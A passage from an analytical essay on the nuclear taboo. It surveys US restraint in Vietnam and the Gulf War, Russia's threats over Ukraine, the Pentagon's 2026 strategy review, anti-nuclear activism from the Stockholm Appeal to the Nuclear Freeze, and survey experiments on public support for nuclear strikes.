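The plans count against any claim that first use was unthinkable in the 1950s and 1960s. Pre-emption and a nuclear response to a tank offensive are both first use, even if, as defenders of the taboo can argue, the plans were for a world war that everyone hoped to deter. Kennedy's secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, privately advised Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, against starting a nuclear war, but Burr and Kimball add that he made an exception for massive Chinese or Soviet attacks on American forces abroad. The evidence for a taboo therefore comes mainly from limited wars and is weakest for a world war, which would have killed the most people.

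Moral discomfort could also lead officials to want smaller nuclear options, the kind Schelling warned against. In the early 1970s Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, sought such options, objecting that it was the height of immorality to have no option except killing 80 million people.

### Vietnam

Johnson made the most quoted statement of the tradition of non-use in a September 1964 speech, when his opponent Barry Goldwater was calling for the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Johnson said that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling noticed that Johnson gave the number of years. Johnson was treating nineteen years of restraint as something valuable, built up over time, that a single nuclear explosion would destroy. That idea is missing from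 the record of the Korean War.

Johnson's private conduct was consistent with the speech. When some officials began to study nuclear options during the 1968 siege of the American base at Khe Sanh, he stopped all contingency planning. A CIA study had predicted that there would be "fundamental revulsion" if the United States broke the taboo, and that allies would condemn it. Rusk later wrote that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations.

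Military judgement was also mostly against using the bomb. In a 1967 study for the Pentagon, the physicist Freeman Dyson and three other scientists concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Southeast Asia, and would do the United States great harm if the other side obtained some and used them in return. Sam Cohen, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that the weapons would be useful there, but Burr's review notes that nobody would pay attention to him. Officials may have ignored him only because they thought he was wrong.

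Nixon had far fewer scruples. He believed that Eisenhower's nuclear threats had ended the Korean War, and he hoped to frighten North Vietnam and the Soviet Union by seeming capable of anything, which he called the "madman theory". In September 1969 Kissinger's aides drafted an escalation plan that proposed nuclear strikes on two railway lines to China and three mountain passes. These were remote military targets in a country without the bomb, the kind of case in which Schelling's line should be hardest to hold. Nixon decided against escalation in early October. Burr and Kimball list his reasons as fear of public reaction at home and abroad, scheduled anti-war demonstrations, and opposition within his administration. Instead, he put American nuclear forces on a secret worldwide alert for 18 days, which the Soviet leadership noticed but ignored.

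In April 1972, White House tapes recorded Nixon returning to the idea of using nuclear weapons. Kissinger had complained that bombing North Vietnam's dikes would drown large numbers of people. "I'd rather use a nuclear bomb," Nixon answered. "Have you got that ready?" Kissinger muttered that it would be too much. Nixon asked whether a nuclear bomb bothered him, and Kissinger seems to have replied, "you wouldn't do it anyway".

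Tannenwald thinks Nixon was bluffing and that both men knew other people's beliefs constrained them. If so, the norm constrained a president who did not share it. But the conversation was private, so there was no enemy to bluff, and Nixon asked whether the bomb was ready, so he did not find its use unthinkable. His restraint is better evidence of concern about a political backlash than of a taboo in the strict sense. North Vietnam also had Soviet and Chinese support, so deterrence may have played some part in the decision.

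### The 1991 Gulf War

Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf. This makes it the clearest case in which fear of nuclear retaliation does not explain why the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons, though Iraq did have chemical weapons.

Senior officials in George H. W. Bush's administration called nuclear weapons "taboo" and "unusable", and said that using them would cost the United States "the moral high ground". Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, refused to "let that genie loose". But Powell recalled in his memoir that he had ordered a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, and that it found that damaging a single armoured division dispersed in the desert would take a considerable number of small weapons. The United States was also winning easily without them. Burr observes in his review that Powell may have feared a bad precedent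 without any ethical discomfort, and that historians know much less about what Bush and his civilian advisers thought.

Schelling believes the United States never faced the temptation to use nuclear weapons in the Gulf War. He is confident that if Iraqi chemical weapons had devastated American troops and Bush had wanted to escalate, the armed forces would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons, because they trained with them and despised chemical weapons. American officials had hinted at a nuclear response to such an attack. The Gulf War shows that the nuclear option had become unattractive and somewhat disreputable by 1991, but not what a president would have done under real pressure.

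### Wargames

Leaders have made few decisions about nuclear use in real crises, and each has several possible causes, so Reid Pauly looked for more cases in the declassified records of wargames, in which American officials and officers act out an imagined crisis. His *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined 26 of these games and considered five possible sources of restraint: deterrence, practicality, precedent, reputation and ethics. The elite players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not their adversary had them.

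Fear of retaliation in kind therefore cannot be the only source of restraint. The games are limited evidence, since an imaginary opponent without the bomb could still have a Soviet patron, and no soldiers die when a player loses. But they have an advantage over memoirs, because the players were arguing about what to do next and had no famous decision to defend afterwards.

### How much was luck?

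In several of the real cases, events made it unnecessary to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The landing at Inchon in September 1950 rescued the American and South Korean troops trapped around Pusan before anyone had to decide whether to use the bomb to save them. China did not invade Taiwan, and Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against American forces.

Nuclear war could also have started by accident. Burr and Kimball credit luck as well as caution for the outcome of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when American ships were harassing Soviet submarines and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons in the area that Washington did not know about. In November 1983, Soviet leaders feared that NATO's Able Archer exercise might be cover for a real strike and readied their nuclear forces. A taboo on first use offers little protection when a government believes it is about to be attacked.

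The length of the record of non-use proves little by itself. If the chance of nuclear use in any one year is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − *p*)^81. For a yearly risk of 5 per cent, that chance is under 2 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. For a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it is 44 per cent, so the record is quite compatible with a risk that, if it continued, would make use more likely than not over the next eight decades. The real risk has surely varied from year to year, but the case for a strong norm still has to rest on what leaders said and did, because the number of years without use cannot support it alone.

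No one knows what would follow a violation of the taboo. Sagan holds that one breach easily disrupts a tradition, while a taboo is more robust. Schelling thought that if nuclear weapons were used again, the horror of Hiroshima might return with even more force, or the weapons might prove effective and lose their stigma.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no treaty that obliges a nuclear-armed state to defend it. When Russia invaded in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and three days later he put Russia's deterrent forces on a special alert. In September, with his army in retreat, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means, said he was not bluffing, and then declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. In October, Russian officials accused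 Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Western governments feared that the accusation was a pretext, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) described it as a disinformation campaign that risked a war between NATO and Russia.

The replies from countries whose support Russia needed may have mattered most. India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart in October 2022 that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. In November China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed both their use and threats to use them. The G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, then declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

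Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and every explanation for non-use fits the case. The United States had warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, which is deterrence even if the reply would probably have been conventional. Ukrainian troops were dispersed, so one small weapon might have achieved little. Russia depended on trade with China and India, which gave it a reason to protect its reputation. The front stabilised before the end of 2022, so Putin may never have faced a defeat that would have tested him. Or he may never have intended to use nuclear weapons. Scholars have no Russian record of private deliberations comparable to the Nixon tapes. Public condemnation by China and India shows that those governments upheld the norm, but it does not show that the norm decided the outcome.

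Nuclear threats were also useful in themselves. Schelling observed that for sixty years states had used nuclear weapons successfully for influence, but never on the battlefield. Fear of escalation made Western governments slower to send Ukraine some weapons, so Russia could benefit from threatening nuclear use despite the norm against it. In 2024 Putin widened the stated conditions for nuclear use. *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* (Aris, 2026) describes Russian nuclear signalling as still escalating this August, after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had lapsed.

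### The Pentagon's 2026 review

The United States is now reconsidering small nuclear weapons. The Defense Department chose to conduct a "nuclear strategy review", which is less formal than the previous administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence who leads the review, said in August that it would not be made public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

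Colby's reasoning is about credibility. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, quotes him as seeking "rationally employable, limited options" that might keep a regional war from escalating. He said large strategic strikes could cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute, or, more plausibly, a president would refuse to order them. An enemy who foresees that refusal might use a small nuclear weapon and expect no nuclear response. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, argues that a greater variety of American weapons would make an adversary less willing to start a limited nuclear war.

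Critics use Schelling's argument against the plans. Joe Cirincione, a veteran arms control analyst, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they would blur the line between conventional and nuclear forces. According to Firstpost's *'Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces'* (2026), he adds that almost every wargame in which players used tactical nuclear weapons escalated rapidly to global war. That is compatible with Pauly's finding, which concerns players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. On 24 November, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the defence secretary to drop the plans, and called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" in a letter quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*.

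The review's effect on the taboo depends on whether the new weapons are for starting a nuclear exchange or for responding to one, and Liang notes that Colby and Correll gave little clue as to which. Weapons reserved for answering a nuclear attack would not breach a taboo on first use. The two men say that declaratory policy, the government's public statement of when it might use nuclear weapons, will not change. But that policy already allows first use in extreme circumstances. In 2022 Colby co-wrote a report that recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry.

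The push also has support beyond the administration. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would authorise new air-launched and ground-launched tactical weapons. Cirincione writes in *The dangerous new Washington consensus for more nuclear weapons* that some former Biden administration officials also want more and different nuclear weapons.

Dulles failed to get small nuclear weapons accepted as ordinary weapons in the 1950s, even with the support of a popular president and an official policy. Colby does not call the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons false, and he presents the new nuclear options as a way to prevent nuclear war. But he treats a president's probable reluctance to order a massive strike as a weakness in deterrence, and proposes weapons that a president would find easier to use.

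## Did anti-nuclear activism help create the norm?

Eisenhower and Dulles blamed world opinion for their failure to make small nuclear weapons acceptable. They would have met little resistance in 1945. About 86 per cent of Americans polled shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, and only pacifists, a few church leaders and some atomic scientists protested. Tannenwald credits much of the later change to a worldwide protest movement and to governments that had no nuclear weapons. If she is right, people with little power helped create a norm that the world's strongest state was trying to prevent.

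She traces the taboo to four factors. Campaigners and international organisations put pressure on governments. Rival states denounced each other's weapons as illegitimate because it suited them, which she calls "normative power politics". Some leaders held back out of conscience or because they doubted that the weapons were useful. Finally, each crisis that ended without nuclear use, for whatever reason, added to a custom that people came to feel obliged to keep. She also allows for chance, writing that the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

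### A separate class of weapon

A weapon is easier to stigmatize if people already see it as different from other weapons. In 1945 the atomic bomb could be compared to two precedents. One was conventional city bombing, and the US Air Force saw the bomb as one more weapon for that purpose. The other was poison gas, which armies had used heavily in the First World War and mostly left unused in the Second. In June 1945 the Franck report, written by a group of atomic scientists, suggested that public opinion might make the bomb unusable too. When news of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the comparison with gas began to worry American officials, and the War Department worked hard to play down the evidence of radiation illness.

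In August 1948 the United Nations put atomic weapons in the same class as chemical weapons. Its Commission for Conventional Armaments, which had to decide which weapons fell outside its remit, defined "weapons of mass destruction" as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable effect. The definition covered atomic weapons of every size, so Dulles was in effect disputing it in 1957 when he wrote that the use of nuclear weapons "need not involve vast destruction".

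Officials of the great powers created the category of "weapons of mass destruction". Campaigners had little to do with its creation, but they used it afterwards. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, drafted the original phrase for a joint statement by the United States, Britain and Canada in November 1945. He later said that he had mainly meant biological weapons.

### The Stockholm Appeal

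In March 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition known as the Stockholm Appeal. Its signatories called for a ban on atomic weapons and said that the first government to use them should be treated as a war criminal. This was already a norm against first use, much as Tannenwald would later describe it. She reports that 500 million people quickly signed.

That number is a weaker measure of public feeling than it seems. The Soviet authorities reported that nearly every adult in the country had signed, and refusing would have taken courage. Moscow also had an obvious interest in a norm against first use, which would have constrained it less than the United States. It had tested its first atomic bomb only the previous August and had a far larger army in Europe than the Americans did. China's leaders promoted the petition hoping it would keep the United States from using the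 bomb in Korea.

American leaders responded to Soviet propaganda by defending nuclear weapons more vigorously. Tannenwald argues that it still mattered, because Western activists, developing countries and UN diplomats were making similar arguments, which made the propaganda harder to dismiss. This is plausible, but Soviet sponsorship also harmed Western campaigners in the long run, since their governments could accuse them of working for Moscow.

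The dates make it hard to claim that grassroots protest created the taboo. In the spring of 1953, the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" of atomic weapons, and Dulles complained of a taboo that October. The Western mass movement, which began only in 1954, could have strengthened the stigma, but some stigma already existed.

### Castle Bravo and the campaign against testing

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Fallout fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Campaigners in Japan collected more than 30 million signatures against hydrogen bombs, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal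 Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

Over the next few years protest spread through Japan, Western Europe and North America. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) formed in the United States in 1957 and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain in 1958. Protesters marched, bought newspaper advertisements and sailed into test zones. Scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in milk products. Tannenwald thinks one of the movement's main accomplishments was to change how people saw nuclear weapons, from very large explosives to something closer to poison. In Price's terms, campaigners grafted the new cause onto the old prohibition of poison.

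Protest could have strengthened the norm only if it changed public opinion, that change worried officials, and those officials then changed policy. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

The effect of protest on public opinion is the hardest to establish. American polls began to show majorities against first use in the mid-1950s, before SANE existed. News of fallout may have alarmed the public and the protesters independently. But the US government was suppressing information about radiation and spreading some claims it knew to be false, so the public depended on independent scientists and peace groups for much of what it knew.

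There is far better evidence that public opinion worried officials. American intelligence analysts reported in June 1955 that the public was pressing governments to ensure that nuclear weapons would not be used in war. In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his policy of "massive retaliation", the threat to answer aggression with overwhelming nuclear force. Western governments also kept peace groups under surveillance and tried to disrupt the meetings of Pugwash, an international group of scientists, which suggests they did not think the movement harmless. But some of the objections that officials recorded came from people outside the protest movement. In 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought nuclear weapons wrong because of his deep religious feelings.

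Anti-nuclear activism most clearly affected policy on nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended tests in 1958, and in 1963 they agreed to ban them everywhere except underground. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf writes that Eisenhower had his own arms control ideas and was not drawn to a test ban, but protest at home and abroad led his administration to give it priority. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the details. The 1963 treaty fits that description. It addressed the fallout that had frightened people but did not limit the arms race, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also given both superpowers a strong reason to reach some agreement.

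A ban on testing does not by itself establish a norm against use. Tannenwald points out that nobody had banned the testing of a weapon before, and argues that the ban reinforced the special status of nuclear weapons. Her argument is reasonable, but she does not cite an official who decided against using the bomb because of the ban.

### The non-nuclear states

As European empires broke up, countries outside the two Cold War blocs gained a majority in the UN General Assembly. On 24 November 1961 the Assembly passed resolution 1653 by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. It declared that using nuclear weapons violated the UN Charter and was "a crime against mankind and civilization". The United States, Britain and France voted against it. The Soviet Union, which had tested the most powerful bomb in history less than a month earlier, voted in favour.

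The resolution was not binding, and the Soviet vote shows that a government risked little by supporting it. Tannenwald has better evidence from American documents of the mid-1960s. US arms control officials argued for a positive response to what they called "growing pressure" from non-aligned states, which wanted a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. The officials hoped such a promise would bring more countries into the NPT and make it easier to resist demands for a general no-first-use pledge. The United States later accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use, under the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 1978 it gave a political assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, with some exceptions.

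Both bargaining and moral pressure contributed to these concessions. Because the United States wanted other countries to renounce nuclear weapons, their governments could ask for something in return, while ordinary protesters had nothing comparable to offer.

### The Nuclear Freeze

Tannenwald thinks the taboo had largely prevailed by the early 1960s, so the protests of the 1980s cannot explain its origin. They are still the best-documented case of activists trying to change a hostile government's nuclear policy.

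In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, began drafting a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups were already calling for the United States to stop on its own. Forsberg told them that if they asked both countries to stop, most Americans would agree. Her proposal did not address the use of nuclear weapons, which is the subject of the taboo.

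Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of winning a nuclear war turned the freeze proposal into a mass movement. In *A Long March*, Weigel estimates that between 500,000 and a million people rallied for it in New York on 12 June 1982. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, calls this the largest political rally in the United States up to that time. In that autumn's referendums, which covered about a third of the American electorate, voters in nine of ten states supported a freeze. Support averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983.

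Much of this support was shallow. California passed its freeze referendum by only 52 to 48 per cent, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. In May 1983 the House of Representatives approved a non-binding freeze resolution, but a week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that November. Reagan won re-election easily in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

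Wittner nevertheless thinks the movement changed Reagan's policy. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Congress eventually paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles originally planned. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, as saying that to get money for weapons "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name".

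Internal records confirm that the White House was worried. Maar found an April 1982 memo in which an aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the freeze was likely to crowd almost every issue except jobs out of public debate. Cavaney thought the movement would be very hard to neutralise and advised against deriding its supporters, whose beliefs might have moral roots. Another aide wanted to co-opt the movement by adopting its language. These memos are good evidence that protest changed what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that it changed his aims, since the new language was meant to protect the build-up.

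But the language had consequences. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles due to go to Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that several officials later said they had designed this "zero option" for the Soviets to refuse. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, at first opposed it because he feared the Soviets would accept. Reagan said the idea came out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were protesting. When Mikhail Gorbachev was ready to accept a very similar deal in 1987, Shultz believed that backing out would be "political dynamite". The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December and destroyed the missiles. This is a clear case of the rhetorical entrapment that Bower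 found in landmine policy. Most of the credit belongs to European protesters, though, since Reagan made the offer before the American movement became prominent.

### The case against the Freeze

The columnist Charles Krauthammer thought the movement was wrong about how to achieve disarmament. He wrote that a freeze would weaken deterrence, delay arms control and remove "any leverage we might have" for real reductions (quoted in Partisan Review, 1986). In *Reagan's critics fumbling to save face*, he later called the movement "nuclear hysteria" and credited Reagan's firmness with forcing the Soviets to dismantle their missiles. The Washington Times (2004) argued that a successful freeze would have kept 108 Pershing II and 464 cruise missiles out of Europe, and that there would have been no treaty because the Soviet Union would have had a monopoly on modern missiles of that kind.

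The sequence of events supports this argument. NATO began deploying the missiles in late 1983 despite enormous demonstrations, and four years later Moscow agreed to give up its own in exchange. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, it is hard to see what the United States would have traded. This is an argument against the freeze as a policy, but a movement can change what a government does without getting what it asks for, and Knopf concludes that this one did. Reagan had meant to delay arms talks until his build-up was complete, and pressure from the movement made him start sooner. Protest may also have helped lead the United States to propose the zero option, which the deployments gave Moscow a reason to accept.

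Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, makes a different objection, that Wittner gives the movement too much credit. Reagan treated it mainly as a threat to his electoral coalition, tried to split it over abortion and school prayer, and continued his build-up "unabated". Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons also long predated the Freeze. In 1945, while still an actor, he belonged to a group that favoured abolishing them. "Unabated" is an overstatement, however, because Congress withheld money for the MX missile in December 1982. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, argued that this was the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapon. But many members of Congress also disliked the plan for basing the missile, so the movement does not deserve all the credit.

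Neither the protests nor the missiles would have produced a treaty in 1987 without a Soviet leader willing, as Gorbachev was, to accept unequal cuts. Wittner calls him a "movement convert" and quotes notes of a Politburo meeting in February 1987, at which Gorbachev described his decision to negotiate separately on the European missiles as a response to world public opinion. The notes are unusually direct evidence because he was speaking privately to colleagues, but they don't show whether he shared the protesters' beliefs or saw a chance to put Washington on the defensive. He also wanted to reduce the burden of military spending. Forsberg thought the movement had probably contributed to his rise, but she told ZNetwork that "the most important things are too big to be sure about". Wittner is much less cautious, concluding that nuclear arms control "resulted primarily" from a worldwide citizens'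 campaign. His evidence supports the smaller claim that the campaign was one of several causes and worked mostly through Congress, European governments and Gorbachev.

### What would have happened without the movement?

In a 2010 interview, Tannenwald conceded that the anti-nuclear movement had achieved no significant disarmament before the end of the Cold War. She said its most important contribution was to make it impossible to think of nuclear weapons as just another weapon. A fair test of that claim would ask whether officials would still have felt constrained in a world with the same bombs, the same destruction of Hiroshima and the same Soviet arsenal, but without the campaigners.

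Most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, and approval fell slowly, to a little over half by 1994. This is evidence against the idea that horror at the bombing was enough by itself to create the norm. The facts about Hiroshima did not produce revulsion in the United States until people came to see them differently, so campaigners may have helped create the norm.

Fear of retaliation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers began to matter only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had emerged. But some of Truman's advisers already feared a wider war in 1950, and Europeans who protested against nuclear weapons in the 1950s knew that a nuclear war would probably be fought where they lived. When an American official complained about allied opinion, he may have been describing moral revulsion, fear or both.

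Caution among leaders also predated the protests, as Truman's restraint shows. Tannenwald's own remark about Eisenhower and Truman implies that one president's attitude may at first have mattered more than any campaign.

Comparing countries provides a little evidence about activism's role. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Yet the Soviet Union and China, which tolerated no independent peace movement for most of the Cold War, did not use nuclear weapons either, and China promised in 1964 never to use them first. So a state can show restraint without protest at home. Tannenwald could answer that foreign opinion still influenced these governments. From about 1977, Moscow was campaigning for a joint no-first-use pledge, and a nuclear threat in Afghanistan would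 have undermined that campaign.

Given the dates, activism probably strengthened and spread the stigma rather than creating it. It had its greatest effect in the later 1950s, when the US government was trying hard to remove the stigma and might otherwise have succeeded.

Some of the scholars who have studied this question were once anti-nuclear activists. Tannenwald writes in the preface to her book that she was involved in the Freeze movement in college, and Knopf organised students for it and later worked against the MX missile. Their involvement is a reason for care with their conclusions where documents are lacking, especially about how much of the public's revulsion campaigners produced. It does not discredit the memos they cite, which were mostly written by people who wanted the movement to fail.

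The closest thing to a controlled test is a statistical study by Knopf (1998), *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*. It found that anti-nuclear protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War, after controlling for other influences. Knopf could compare years when the United States sought talks with years when it did not. The same comparison is impossible for nuclear use, because no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, regardless of the level of protest.

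## How strongly do publics and officials oppose nuclear use today?

Researchers have to use invented crises to compare decisions for and against nuclear use. In a survey experiment, they write several versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as how many soldiers a nuclear strike would save, and randomly assign each participant to read one. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so if many more people in one group support the strike, the detail that differed is the likely cause. These experiments can separate motives that are hard to distinguish in archives. One of Nixon's advisers in 1969 could have thought a nuclear strike was wrong, useless and dangerous, but a researcher can describe a strike that is sure to work and see who still objects.

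Most study participants have been ordinary citizens. Their opinions matter to the argument because in 2005 Tannenwald associated the taboo with "a widespread revulsion toward nuclear weapons", and because several presidents held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they feared the public's reaction.

### When the bomb works better

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans how the United States should destroy an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria, varying how much more likely a nuclear strike was to succeed than a conventional one. Support for the nuclear strike grew with this advantage, reaching 55.7 per cent in one version of the story and 77.2 per cent in another, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. In a harsher test, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work but would kill about 25,000 Syrian civilians,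 compared with 100 for the conventional strike. Even then, 39 per cent preferred the nuclear strike, and 52 per cent said they would approve if they learned of it afterwards.

Press and colleagues concluded that Americans' reluctance to use nuclear weapons is weak and bears little resemblance to a taboo. People who opposed a strike seemed mostly afraid of setting a precedent that other states would later follow against the United States or its allies, a fear someone could have without any moral objection to nuclear weapons.

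The gap between 39 and 52 per cent matters when comparing these studies, because some measure what people prefer and others what they would approve. Some citizens who would have chosen differently will back a president who has already acted. A leader worried about a backlash would care most about approval.

### Hiroshima moved to Iran

Americans had grown less approving of the 1945 bombings over the decades, either because they had come to reject nuclear use or because they no longer felt the fear and anger of that war. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tried to find out which by recreating Truman's choice with a new enemy. In the scenario, as summarised in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, at a cost of about 20,000 more American lives,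 or try to end the war by bombing a major Iranian city. Depending on the version, the attack is a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill two million, or a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

Nearly 60 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million people, although fewer preferred it when they had to choose between the strike and an alternative. The result suggests that much of the change in opinion about Hiroshima came from people's growing distance from the war.

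The psychologist Paul Slovic and his co-authors have since tested how support for a nuclear strike changes with the number of Americans who would die without one. For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), they gave versions of the Iran scenario to 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024, with nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Participants read that the United States would probably win the ground war without a nuclear strike, but that a strike would end it sooner. The versions said that continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 more Americans, except for one that did not mention American deaths. In that version, about one person in seven preferred the nuclear strike, compared with more than a fifth when the number was 100. When it was 40,000, half preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 35.9 per cent preferred one that would kill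 two million. Only about 200 people answered each version, so these figures could be off by several percentage points.

The prohibition is not absolute, because it weakens as the losses from observing it rise. Yet in this first round of questions, a clear majority never favoured the nuclear strike. About 70 per cent of all answers favoured continuing the ground war, which in most versions of the question meant accepting a thousand or more additional American deaths.

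Slovic and colleagues also asked about eight attitudes that they regard as punitive, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to prefer the 100,000-death strike, but the two parties' rates were almost identical, at 46.9 and 46.7 per cent, among people who held at least five of these attitudes. Some of the most punitive respondents denied that Iran had any innocent civilians. Campaigns against weapons usually appeal to sympathy for innocent victims, which is unlikely to persuade people who think the victims are guilty.

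Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in four nuclear-armed democracies for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) and found that the British, French and Israeli publics, like the American public, would support nuclear strikes in some circumstances. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* argues that Israeli support would probably be higher in a real emergency than in a survey, especially if an enemy had used nuclear weapons first.

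### The weapon or the deaths?

A person who rejects a nuclear strike may be objecting only to the deaths it would cause. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) separated objections to the weapon from objections to the deaths with a conjoint experiment, which varies several details at random at the same time. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might bomb a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. Each person judged ten pairs of strikes. A strike could use nuclear, chemical, biological, conventional or cyber weapons, or cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. It had a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

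Respondents picked nuclear strikes 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if they had not cared about the type of weapon. Given a choice between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a moderate chance, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike.

Respondents also rated their approval of each strike from 1 to 5. With everything else equal, changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear lowered approval by 0.91 points. Raising the death toll from "some" to "massive" lowered it by 0.57, and a better chance of success raised it by only 0.18. Allison and colleagues nevertheless call casualties the main determinant of support. Respondents also put casualties first, with 71.4 per cent rating them very important, compared with 57.6 per cent for the weapon. Judging by the approval scores, people may underestimate how strongly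 they react to the word "nuclear".

The regression results imply that, against the same target and with the same chance of success, a conventional strike that killed a massive number of people would score about 2.2, while a nuclear strike that killed only some people would score about 1.8. This fits the view, held by both Schelling and Tannenwald, that people see a bright line around nuclear weapons. But respondents may not have believed that a nuclear bomb would kill only "some" people, in which case part of the penalty for using nuclear weapons still reflects expected deaths.

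Fear of retaliation may also explain the low scores, since China and Russia can answer in kind. Allison and colleagues think it played a secondary role, because respondents expected a significant counterattack after almost any strike (about 87 per cent for both conventional and chemical weapons). However, the researchers did not ask how severe the counterattack would be, and a nuclear reply is far worse than a conventional one. Earlier experiments generally found more support for nuclear strikes on enemies without nuclear weapons than on nuclear-armed ones.

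Chemical and biological strikes lost almost as much approval as nuclear ones, 0.73 and 0.76 points. Cluster munitions lost only 0.24 points, and cyber attacks got about as much approval as conventional ones. Respondents therefore distinguished most sharply between "weapons of mass destruction," a class UN officials defined in 1948, and other weapons. Researchers disagree about which weapons in that class people dislike most. Michal Smetana and colleagues found in 2023 that Americans disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear ones, perhaps because they associate gas with rogue states.

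### What else is on the list

Support for a nuclear strike also depends on the alternatives. Respondents in the East China Sea experiment could choose from a range of non-nuclear strikes, which may be one reason they were less willing to use nuclear weapons than people in earlier studies.

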